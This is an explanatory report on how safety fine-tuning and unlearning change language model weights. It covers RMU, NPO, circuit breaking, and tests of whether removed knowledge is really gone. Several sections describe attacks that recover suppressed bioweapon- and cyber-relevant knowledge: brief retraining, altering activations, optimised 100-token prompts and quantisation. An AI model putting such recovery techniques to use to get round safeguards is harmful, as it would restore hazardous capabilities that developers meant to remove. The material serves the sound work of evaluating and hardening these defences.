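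| A licence key | Pentium G6951; Xeon processors with On Demand | $50 for the Pentium. The manufacturer supports the result, but can stop selling keys. |
| Laboratory work on one chip | Blown eFuses, including later Alder Lake chips; laser cuts; the i486SX's bond wire | Probably more than another processor would cost, with no guarantee that the unit works. |
| A newly manufactured chip | Later i486SX chips with no FPU on the die | The price of a different processor. |

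The third row is the least certain because it is based on what a laboratory could plausibly do, not on a documented case. It also covers jobs of very different difficulty. A bond wire is visible under an ordinary microscope, while an eFuse is about a thousandth of a millimetre long and sits among many that look the same. As with the i486SX, few people would have a reason to try, since someone who needs AVX-512 can buy a processor that supports it.

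## What do safety fine-tuning and unlearning change in the weights?

A developer who wants to disable part of a finished language model has no wire to disconnect and no fuse to blow. The usual tool is more training, with a loss that falls as the model gets worse at something. Most of the methods below fit a formula that Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write as

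total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model stops responding to the forget set as it did before. The retain loss stays low as long as the model performs well on the retain set, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which determines which weights change and by how much.

### Refusal training

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. The developer collects pairs of replies to the same request, one a refusal and the other a real answer, and trains the model to favour the refusal. A popular procedure for this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the form given by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, the loss for one pair is

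−(1/β) × log σ( β × log[P(refusal) / P₀(refusal)] − β × log[P(answer) / P₀(answer)] )

P is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how soon the loss levels off once P/P₀ is higher for the refusal than for the other reply.

The loss falls whenever the refusal becomes more likely relative to the answer. It doesn't measure what the model knows, so a model can reach a low loss by learning to recognise the request and open with an apology. To keep the model from refusing everything, developers mix in harmless requests for which the answer is preferred to the refusal, as Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) did in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

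### Making the forget set less probable

Gradient difference is the most direct unlearning method. Its loss is

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where L is the ordinary next-token loss. Lee and colleagues used it on their bilingual model, where each step made the model worse at predicting Korean and better at predicting English.

The first term has no lower bound, because halving a token's probability adds one bit to its loss however small the probability already is. Training can therefore keep making the model's Korean worse long after it is useless. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the forget-set loss with no retain term, a procedure called gradient ascent. The model's general ability soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. They attribute this to the size of the training steps, which doesn't shrink once the model has forgotten an example.

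*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unlearning methods, concludes that gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of reversing the original training, and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy, keeps only the half of DPO that concerns the unwanted reply:

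forget loss = (2/β) × log( 1 + [P(text) / P₀(text)]^β )

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the one used in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is P/P₀. With β set to 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the text is a hundredth as probable as it was, so text the model has already forgotten has little further effect on the weights. On a test with biographies of 200 fictitious authors, NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods had difficulty forgetting a tenth.

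Maximum entropy has a definite end point. Its forget loss is

D(P, uniform)

where D measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being all equal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero when the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50,000. A model at that point has no preference about how a Korean sentence continues.

All three methods set a target for the model's output but not for where the change should happen, so the correction can pass back through every layer and alter any weight. This fits the scattered edits in Boglioni and colleagues' experiment with planted facts.

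### What RMU does at one layer

When text comes from the forget set, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) scrambles a language model's internal activity partway up its stack of layers. A layer's activity is the list of several thousand numbers it produces for each token, which the next layer takes as input.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method together with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless biology knowledge that stands in for bioweapon-relevant knowledge. The first version of the method, called CUT, trained the model to shift its activity in a "novice" direction, which the researchers computed by comparing its activity on prompts that called it a novice in the subject with its activity on prompts that called it an expert. The later version uses a random direction instead, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still lists it among the most widely used unlearning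 methods.

In the notation of Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, slightly simplified, the loss is

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the text, and h₀ is the original model's activity at the same layer. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, c is the length of the target, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. Dang and colleagues applied this at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers, for 500 steps with c = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

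If the activity had only two numbers and u were (0.6, 0.8), the target for all forget-set text would be 6.5 × (0.6, 0.8), or (3.9, 5.2). The other figures below are invented too.

| Sentence | Activity before | Target | Activity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set: from a virology paper | (2, −1) | (3.9, 5.2) | (3.8, 5.1) |
| Retain set: from an article on bridges | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3.01, 1) |

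The virology sentence starts at a squared distance of about 42 from its target and ends at 0.02. Every other virology sentence moves to nearly the same place, so the activity no longer carries much information about which sentence the model is reading. The bridge sentence hardly moves, because α greatly increases the loss from any drift. A shift of only 0.1 in one of its numbers would add 1,200 × 0.01, or 12, to the loss.

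Dang and colleagues saw both effects of the forget term in the real model. The forget-set activity grew towards length c, and when c was large enough, it pointed almost exactly along u. RMU works well only if the activity starts out shorter than c. In the middle and later layers, the activity was already longer than 6.5, and RMU had little effect there until the researchers scaled the target to the activity's original length.

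RMU changes only the weights in layers 5, 6 and 7. Later layers can't affect the activity at layer 7, and RMU's designers found that changing the chosen layer and the two before it was enough. The other 29 layers keep exactly the weights they had, so the layers above 7 still hold whatever they stored about virology. But on virology text, those upper layers now receive nearly the same input for every sentence, so their output is wrong or meaningless. They still work normally on an article about bridges, because the input they receive is the same as before.

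RMU works well by the usual tests. Dang and colleagues report that it cut Zephyr's score on WMDP-Bio from 63.7 to 28.8 per cent (guessing would score 25), while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, slipped from 58.1 to 56.8. But RMU distinguishes crudely between text to forget and text to retain. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU version of Zephyr how to protect themselves from bacteria, the reply began with sensible advice about washing hands but became incoherent within a few lines, apparently because the word "bacteria" was enough to trigger the scrambling.

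RMU isn't always the best choice. Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After maximum entropy unlearning, the model scored 80 per cent on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. RMU did worse on both, with scores of 62 and 6.8 per cent.

### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking also changes internal activity, but without a fixed destination. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, group it with RMU as a method that reroutes harmful activity, in this case to directions at right angles to the original. The forget loss is

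max( 0, cos[h(harmful text), h₀(harmful text)] )

The cosine is 1 when the new activity points the same way as the old and 0 when they are at right angles. If a harmful sentence had the activity (2, −1), moving it to (1, 2) would bring the loss to zero. Moving it to any activity that points away from the original would do the same, so different sentences can end up with different activities. A retain term like RMU's keeps the activity on ordinary text where it was.

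Developers usually apply circuit breaking to examples of harmful replies, and it should disrupt a harmful answer that the model has already started to give. Its purpose is therefore close to that of refusal training, but its method is closer to that of RMU.

### The wrapper account

In the influential paper *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) considered three ways fine-tuning could make a capability seem to vanish. It could delete the capability, add a small transformation on top of it, or strengthen another capability that takes its place. They mostly found the small transformation, which is the wrapper mentioned earlier.

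Jain and colleagues took a small model that was good at counting the a's in a string and fine-tuned it to count b's instead. The training strings always had one more b than a, so the model could get them right by counting the a's and adding one. After fine-tuning, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count a's. Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored much of that ability and made the model worse at counting b's, as one would expect if those neurons were adding the one. A simple readout of the model's internal activity could still recover the number of a's.

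In a test closer to real use, they trained language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. When they reversed the fine-tuning, the models returned to writing twists sooner than a comparison model that had never trained on stories with twists learned to write them. The size of the effect is less clear than the summary suggests, because several of the fine-tuned models were still putting twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories and so had less of the behaviour to recover. The fairest test is of the models that had dropped to 12 per cent, the same rate as the comparison model. After 300 steps, they were putting twists in 69 and 81 per cent of their stories, against 44 per cent for the comparison model.

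The wrapper account covered ordinary fine-tuning, with learning rates at least ten times lower than in the original training. In the counting experiments, a higher rate sometimes changed the underlying computation as well. Jain and colleagues didn't test NPO or RMU. They ended by calling for methods that delete unsafe capabilities more thoroughly, and unlearning might have been one.

### Is unlearning deeper than refusal?

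Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may still contain the knowledge needed to answer them. Its developer may want to keep that knowledge, for example so that the model can recognise such requests. Unlearning is meant to leave the model unable to answer, whoever asks and however they ask.

Łucki and colleagues compared safety fine-tuning and unlearning directly by using DPO (refusal training), NPO and RMU to suppress Zephyr's knowledge of dangerous biology. They scored each model by the option to which it gave the highest probability, so that a written refusal would not count as ignorance. The original model scored 64.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio. RMU reduced this to 29.9 per cent, NPO to 29.5 and refusal training to 27.9. Refusal training therefore looked the most thorough, but it also did the most damage to general knowledge.

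Translating the activity of intermediate layers directly into answers gave up to 48 per cent accuracy in the refusal-trained model, 39 per cent in the NPO model and 32 per cent in the RMU model, so RMU hides the knowledge best from someone who reads only that activity.

The methods that hid the knowledge better did not remove more of it. Łucki and colleagues altered the RMU model's activity while it ran, without changing any weights, and its score returned to 64.7 per cent, level with the original. The same approach brought the refusal-trained model to 51 per cent and the NPO model to 45. The recovered knowledge must therefore have been in the weights all along. The researchers also looked for the smallest set of weights responsible for each suppression, which came to 0.9 per cent of the total for RMU, 2.0 for NPO and 2.4 for refusal training. Disabling those weights raised every model's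 score by at least ten points. Brief further training also undid much of the suppression in all three models.

RMU's designers assumed an attacker who could only send prompts. The results come from one model with seven billion weights, but they fit the survey by Shankar and colleagues. The survey distinguishes suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal representations behind it, and true forgetting, where the model matches one trained without the data. None of the families of methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

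### Why the edits are shallow

Recent explanations look at which parts of a model's activity the edits change. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, recorded the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model, on forget-set text and ranked directions by how much the activity varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed activity along the dominant directions. Relearning then reversed those changes, often by more than 90 per cent, while changes along the minor directions were more durable.

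Both patterns have the same cause. The update to a weight is proportional to the activity coming into it, so the directions with the most activity receive the largest changes, whether the training is meant to remove a skill or restore it. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k × variance × steps)

where k is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, relearning that has reversed 95 per cent of the change along the first will have reversed only about 3 per cent along the second.

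Sondej and colleagues add that the dominant directions aren't specific to the forget set. In the same Llama model, the 50 largest directions for dangerous biology also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation on retain text. These directions translated into broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the", while the specialised facts appeared in the smaller directions. Four standard unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent of the analysed update into those 50 directions, and a simulated relearning run put 34 per cent there. This overlap would explain why unlearning is easy to reverse and why it damages general ability.

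If the explanation is right, keeping edits out of the dominant directions should make them last longer. Sondej and colleagues built a method that puts only about 6 per cent of its update in those directions, and found the update much harder to reverse. Xiao and colleagues had more mixed results. On a test of cybersecurity knowledge, a model treated with RMU scored 54.6 per cent after relearning, and adding their correction lowered the score only to 53.9. Adding the correction to an earlier technique that also avoids dominant directions lowered the score from 50.5 to 43.3. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Sondej and Yang devised that earlier technique.

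Fan and colleagues looked at the shape of the loss instead. Imagine the forget loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Unlearning moves the model to a low point. If this point is a narrow pit, which researchers call a sharp minimum, a small step in almost any direction leads out of it and the capability starts to return. Fan and colleagues found steep surroundings of this kind after NPO. They then trained the model to keep the forget loss low even under the worst small change to the weights, which is roughly the same as minimising

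forget loss + ρ × steepness of the forget loss

where ρ is the size of the change. Both versions started at 26 per cent on WMDP-Bio. After relearning on 20 examples, the ordinary NPO model scored 43 per cent and the smoothed one 30.

Smoothing slows relearning, but sharpness can't be the whole explanation. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the landscape sometimes becomes flatter after unlearning. Fan and colleagues also suggest that RMU is vulnerable because it changes only three layers, while someone retraining the model can change all of them. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) tested flatness separately, in networks that read house numbers from photographs. Networks trained to have a flat landscape handled unlearning better than ordinary ones. Networks trained long after they had fit their data did better still, which the researchers attribute to representations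 that overlap less.

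## How can a removed capability be told from a suppressed one?

Oleg Kashirin found out whether two 486SX chips had an FPU by opening them and looking. Nobody can inspect a model's weights for a capability this way, so researchers train the model further to see whether the capability comes back and how much training that takes.

### Why scores and weight changes prove little

The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP-Bio, not far above guessing. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that training the model on just five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4 per cent, two points short of the original model's. Five examples can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the model probably still had most of them before this training. *Erased, but Not Gone*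 (2026) argues that tests of output alone can overestimate unlearning for this reason, and that the proper comparison is with a model retrained without the forget set.

How far the weights have moved is no better as evidence. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a model with 14 billion weights. This moved the weights about fifteen times as far as RMU did, but the model's score on dangerous cybersecurity knowledge fell only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent.

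Knowing which weights moved helps distinguish removal from suppression. Chen and colleagues devised a score that is high when the changes fall on weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set. Across 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 (a perfect predictor would get −1) with how much the models later recovered, compared with −0.36 for distance. But it ranks similar methods poorly. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured how sensitive a model's loss was to each weight before and after unlearning. RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7 per cent on forget-set text and 6 per cent on related text that the model should have kept. Ataee and Triantafillou treat such shifts as evidence of change, not as proof that the knowledge has gone.

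### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, started from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights should end up the same in both cases, apart from the usual randomness of training. In symbols,

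I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Their test estimates this indirectly. The tester collects facts chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain (1975) and the year Pac-Man came out (1980), and splits them at random into two groups, T and V. The tester applies the unlearning method to both groups, then retrains the model on T and asks it about V.

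The facts in T, such as the year Pac-Man came out, give no information about the facts in V, such as the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model retrained on T does much better than chance on V, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on T can bring them out because unlearning usually hides both groups in the same way, so undoing the hiding for T tends to undo it for V.

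Deeb and Roger ran the test on Llama 3, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. They used four datasets:

- events of the twentieth century and their years;
- questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, grouped into categories with little in common;
- 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, left after they removed near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill;
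- invented people with random years of birth.

The model already knew much of the material in the first three from its original training. It had to learn the birthdays through fine-tuning before anyone could try to unlearn them.

The methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than a twentieth. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. They then calculated

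recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

On the three datasets from original training, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. The rate is defined as a share of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, although the abstract describes it as a share of the accuracy before unlearning. Both models need the retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score.

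Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent on V, and 72 per cent after retraining on T. Unlearning cuts the score to 30 per cent, and retraining on T brings it back to 64. The recovery rate is 64 ÷ 72, or 89 per cent. The formula doesn't subtract the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a model that guessed every answer would still have a recovery rate of 25 ÷ 72, or 35 per cent. Subtracting chance from both figures gives 39 ÷ 47, or 83 per cent, which leads to the same conclusion.

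Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, the model still did well on the held-out years after retraining. RMU had badly damaged the model's other abilities without removing the dates.

### Why recently added facts mislead

On the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and the wrong-answer method had rates below 35 per cent. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, their models must have got fewer than 35 per cent of the held-out birthdays right. A model that had never seen the birthdays got at most 31.2 per cent right after the same retraining. By this test, these two methods had removed most of the birthday information from the model.

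Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which fits the wrapper account. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that models tend to lose older material when trained on something new. If a model forgets recently added facts during unlearning, this tendency may be part of the cause.

Many published results depend on facts of this kind. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested NPO on TOFU, a set of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the authors' biographies and then try to make it forget them. Success on TOFU may therefore overstate how well a method would remove something the model learned in its original training.

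Deeb and Roger had only one dataset of late-added facts, and the result was sensitive to small errors in the data. In an earlier version, a few invented names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. A reviewer's question led them to the duplicates, and fixing them reversed the finding for two methods.

### The test in 2026

Xiao and colleagues used the same test on Llama-3.1-8B to evaluate their correction for shallow edits. They retrained each model for many passes over T and kept the best result after some smoothing. Their accuracy figure is the average probability the model assigns to the right answer, so it isn't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's. The table shows their results, in per cent, for dangerous biology and for the years of historical events. The original model scored 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on years.

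| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining on T | Years, after unlearning | Years, after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 29.0 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 25.9 | 66.7 | 27.9 | 63.4 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| A relative of circuit breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| The same, with Sondej and Yang's technique | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
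| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' correction as well | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

The older methods mostly did as badly as they had in 2024. Models treated with two of them ended up with higher biology scores than the original model, presumably because training on T made them better at such questions or more confident in their answers. Deeb and Roger's denominator allows for this effect, but Xiao and colleagues didn't report the corresponding figure for the original model.

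In the last row, by contrast, the model was close to guessing on biology after retraining, and its MMLU score had fallen by less than a point. RMU had lowered that score by nearly 20 points. The combination worked less well on cybersecurity, where retraining raised the score to 31.6 per cent. Replacing Xiao and colleagues' correction with Fan and colleagues' smoothing kept it to 28.5 per cent. On Qwen3-8B, another open-weight model, the cybersecurity score rose to 36.4 per cent even with the full combination.

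Xiao and colleagues also tried a harsher test, in which the tester trains the unlearned model to imitate the original model's internal activity on T. The model unlearned by gradient ascent recovered to 64.7 per cent on biology, while the one unlearned with the full combination reached only 28.0. The test is a good way to look for remaining traces of a capability, though nobody who already had the original model would need to recover the capability this way.

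### Counting the training instead

Other researchers count the training needed to match a model trained on everything, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medical papers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries several settings and reports the fewest fine-tuning steps an altered model needs to reach the unfiltered model's loss. It also estimates how much computing an unfiltered model would need in training to do only as well as the altered one. If that were a hundredth of the usual amount, the altered model would know about as much of the subject as an ordinary model trained with that little computing.

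When a capability counts as recovered depends on the target. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) counts a capability as recovered at the first checkpoint where the filtered model matches the unfiltered one. It compares two versions of this rule, one requiring a match on every laboratory measurement and the other only on the average. A model can match the average while still lagging on some measurements, and if the score is noisy, it may first reach the target by luck.

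The choice of baseline matters even more. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), a model trained on very little of the programming language Rust needed only 13 to 28 per cent as much Rust to reach a given accuracy as an unfiltered model had needed from the start of its training. The filtered model had already learned a good deal about programming in general, while the unfiltered model had started from nothing. That difference is a likelier explanation for the ratio than suppressed knowledge of Rust. A fair baseline is the oracle model, which has the same general training as the filtered model.

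The token count and the Deeb and Roger test can give different results. Some methods aim to make fine-tuning slow or unstable, which raises the token count even if the knowledge is still there. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise. By trying many training settings, they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

A model may also need very few tokens to relearn something that was completely removed. Once a model has truly lost a list of random birthdays, retraining it on some won't bring back the others, but anyone who has the list could teach it all of them again with a few pages of text. An oracle model would need about as little text, so dividing by the oracle's token count corrects for this.

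Only the token count works for a skill such as Korean, because nobody can divide a language into two independent halves. A model that trains on some Korean sentences learns vocabulary and grammar that help with the rest. Deeb and Roger say the same of coding and acknowledge that their test doesn't cover such skills.

### Shortcuts, re-teaching and weak testers

A model can do surprisingly well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. Fan and colleagues' NPO model returned to only 43 per cent after relearning, so that score doesn't by itself show that the biology came back.

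O'Brien and colleagues made two cleaner sets of questions. The first contains the 868 questions left after they dropped every one that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second contains 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options, and they scored the probability of each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. The two sets sometimes gave different results. Altering a filtered model's internal activity raised its multiple-choice score considerably but not its score on the separately scored answers, which suggests that the model had become better at multiple choice rather than at biology.

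Deeb and Roger's test could be misleading in the same way on the WMDP questions, because a model might learn from T to pick the longest answer and then do the same on V. That rule doesn't help on their history questions, where every option is a year, and the recovery rate there was also above 88 per cent.

The result also depends on how the tester scores multiple-choice answers. Feng and colleagues compared scoring by the probability of the answer's letter (A, B, C or D) with scoring by the probability of its text. After fine-tuning, unlearned models mostly regained the original score when judged by letter but not when judged by text, and the difference was especially clear for NPO.

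A relearning test can also add information to the model being tested. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it could never have known the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that a model can learn. Deeb and Roger's control, the 31.2 per cent result for unseen birthdays, rules out this effect in their experiment, and any relearning result needs a similar control.

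Even a prompt can carry information. Łucki and colleagues used an optimised string of 100 tokens to raise their RMU model's score on WMDP-Bio to close to 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, can hold 100 × log₂(32,000), or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the right answers to 55 per cent of roughly 1,300 four-way questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or about 1,430 bits. The answers would therefore fit, but Łucki and colleagues built the string from fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the rest, though it could have held a rule of thumb.

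Weak testing causes the opposite error, making a suppressed capability look removed. Chen and colleagues had models relearn the TOFU facts under many settings and scored how much of the forgotten text each model gave back, from 0 to 1. The RMU model started at 0.035. At the lowest of five learning rates (the size of each training step) it reached only 0.047, but at double that rate it reached 0.461. At the highest rate it scored only 0.134, because the training damaged the model overall. A tester who tried only the lowest or the highest rate would have concluded that RMU was durable. Chen's team also tried five optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes), and three of them didn't provide a useful test.

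Stopping early has the same effect. Chen and colleagues' own method, which deletes weights that matter mainly for the forget set, scored 0.120 after one pass through the training examples and 0.752 after ten, while RMU went from 0.461 to 0.999. But the training examples included the forgotten facts, and a model not previously trained on those facts also rose to 0.365 after ten passes. Some of the late recovery was therefore new learning, and only the comparison with that model shows how much.

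### What it means when nothing comes back

If held-out facts return after retraining, and a control shows that the retraining couldn't have taught them, unlearning left them in the weights. If they don't return, they may be gone, or the tester may not have found a way to recover them.

Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering T would not uncover V. They tried to build a difficult case of this sort by teaching a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then training only the second half to hide some of those birthdays while still giving others. The information had to be in the first half, which the second round of training left unchanged. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on T quickly brought it back to 83 per cent. The test therefore works against fairly selective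 hiding, but a method designed to defeat it might still succeed.

Sample size also limits the result. Deeb and Roger tested each method on two sets of 157 held-out questions, which gives a margin of error of up to about 5.5 points. Xiao and colleagues had only 144 biology questions and held out a fifth of them, about 29. The fall from 64 per cent to 26 is too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions, but the gap between their two best methods, 29.7 and 26.4 per cent, is too small to show which is better.

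A negative result also applies only to the kinds of recovery that someone tried. Xiao and colleagues didn't test hostile prompts or quantisation. Other researchers have found that quantisation, which rounds weights to save memory, can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. When a tester measures how much training recovery takes, a failure to recover gives only a minimum. If a model hasn't regained a capability after 5,000 steps, recovery at those settings would take more than 5,000 steps, but it might take only 6,000.

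## Which removals made after training survive further fine-tuning?

Most removals made after training don't survive further fine-tuning for long. When outsiders attack a protected model, the protection usually fails within several hundred training steps, and sometimes even harmless fine-tuning weakens it. Three unlearning methods published in 2026 did much better, but their designers ran the tests, and the attacks used less text than a novel contains.

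The size of an attack depends on how many examples the attacker has, how often the model trains on them and how many settings the attacker tries. Chen and colleagues found that the same amount of training can recover far more at a different learning rate, so the number of training steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's size.

### Spectral unlearning

The newest of the three methods, from November, can be combined with most forget losses, because it changes only how training turns the loss into changes to the weights. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, kept the losses of gradient difference, NPO and RMU but replaced the usual optimiser, which scales the change to each weight separately. Their update treats a whole matrix of weights together. The gradient, which is the change that the loss calls for, can be written as

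G = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the strength of the pull along each one. The update is

ΔW = −η × UVᵀ

where η is the learning rate. Σ has dropped out, so a direction with a pull of 10 and a direction with a pull of 0.1 receive changes of the same size. (The exact calculation is too slow for a large model, so in practice they approximate it.)

The relearning test used TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and Llama models with one and three billion weights. Each model first unlearned 400 questions and answers, a tenth of the dataset, and then trained on 40 of them. They measured how easily someone could extract the rest of a forgotten answer, word for word, by supplying its opening. With all three losses, less of the text was recoverable at the end under the spectral update than under the ordinary one. NPO with the spectral update stayed close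 to an oracle model throughout. The results are plotted as curves, without exact numbers.

The oracle strengthens this test. The tests of the other two methods had no oracle, because their models had learned the material in their original training. But the attack was very small, at 40 questions, and the biographies, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, were easy to remove. A test of exact wording can also miss facts that the model recovers but words differently. On WMDP-Bio, the spectral update lowered the NPO model's score from 51 to 41 per cent, but the relearning test didn't cover that model.

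Choi and colleagues suggest that, with RMU, their update lasts longer because it moves activations on the forget set farther from where they started, so relearning has more to undo. It may also last longer because it makes changes of equal size in every direction. That should put more of the edit into the minor directions, where relearning reverses changes slowly.

### RepSelect

RepSelect, published in June, keeps its edits out of the dominant directions and was tested more broadly than the other two methods. Its designers, Sondej and colleagues, used three models with between 8 and 16 billion weights. They tried to remove five things: dangerous biology, dangerous cybersecurity, facts about famous people, harmful replies about animals, and flattery of the user. They compared RepSelect with five other methods, including gradient difference, NPO and RMU. They stopped each method once it had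 changed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount.

The attack trained each unlearned model for ten passes over 250 to 447 texts of the same kind as the forgotten ones. These texts didn't overlap with the questions and replies used for scoring, and the researchers reported results from the point when the attack had recovered the most. The flattery texts were the longest, typically 296 tokens each, so the largest attack used about 74,000 tokens of text.

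RepSelect did best in all 15 combinations of model and material. After relearning, the probability of the forgotten answer was still below its original level, and the drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the next-best method (median 10).

This ratio doesn't show how much of the capability is left. Suppose, using invented figures, that the original model gave each token of the right answer a probability of 0.40. If that probability after the attack is 0.39 with the best rival method and 0.20 with the new one, the new method's drop is 20 times as large, but half of the original probability remains. The rivals were also easy to beat, because under the limit on disturbance, NPO and RMU hardly lowered the Llama model's answer probability on biology even before the attack.

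The probabilities themselves are more informative. On biology, the Llama model's was 0.017 after RepSelect and 0.033 after the attack, so very little came back. On harmful replies about animals, it was 0.128 before the attack and 0.178 after it. Sondej and colleagues give the lasting reduction there as 13 per cent per token. They point out that such reductions multiply over a reply:

0.87⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001

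A particular 50-token reply therefore becomes about a thousand times less likely. But a model can express the same harmful advice in many ways, so the chance that it gives some version of it may fall much less.

Before the attack, several other methods looked as good as RepSelect on the animal replies, but the attack fully reversed their unlearning. Scores before the attack were also misleading about longer unlearning. In early experiments with RepSelect, more passes through the forget set led to lower scores before the attack but higher scores after it. The researchers concluded that later changes to the weights are less durable than earlier ones, and settled on a single pass.

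They also found that a tendency can be hard to unlearn if the model seldom shows it. So they trained a temporary add-on to bring out the unwanted behaviour, calculated the unlearning update with the add-on in place, and then discarded the add-on. Without this step, RepSelect lost between 14 and 66 per cent of its benefit on famous people, flattery and harmful replies about animals. The step made little difference on biology and cybersecurity, which the models would discuss anyway.

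In another test, an attacker who knew how RepSelect works adapted the training to it. This recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning, 0.023 against 0.033 for biology on the Llama model.

### Unlearning in the minor components

The May method from Xiao and colleagues also avoids the dominant directions, but through the forget loss. It removes those directions from the model's activity before calculating that loss, which pushes the changes into the minor directions.

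Their attack was longer than the one on RepSelect. It made 100 passes through about 350 short sentences for biology, roughly twelve times as many sentence readings as in RepSelect's biology test. It also made 100 passes through about 490 sentences for cybersecurity, and 30 passes for the dates of historical events. Their best combination worked on both Llama and Gemma2-9B, another open-weight model. After the attack, Gemma scored 28.1 per cent on biology and 24.3 per cent on cybersecurity. The combination worked least well on Qwen3-8B's knowledge of cybersecurity.

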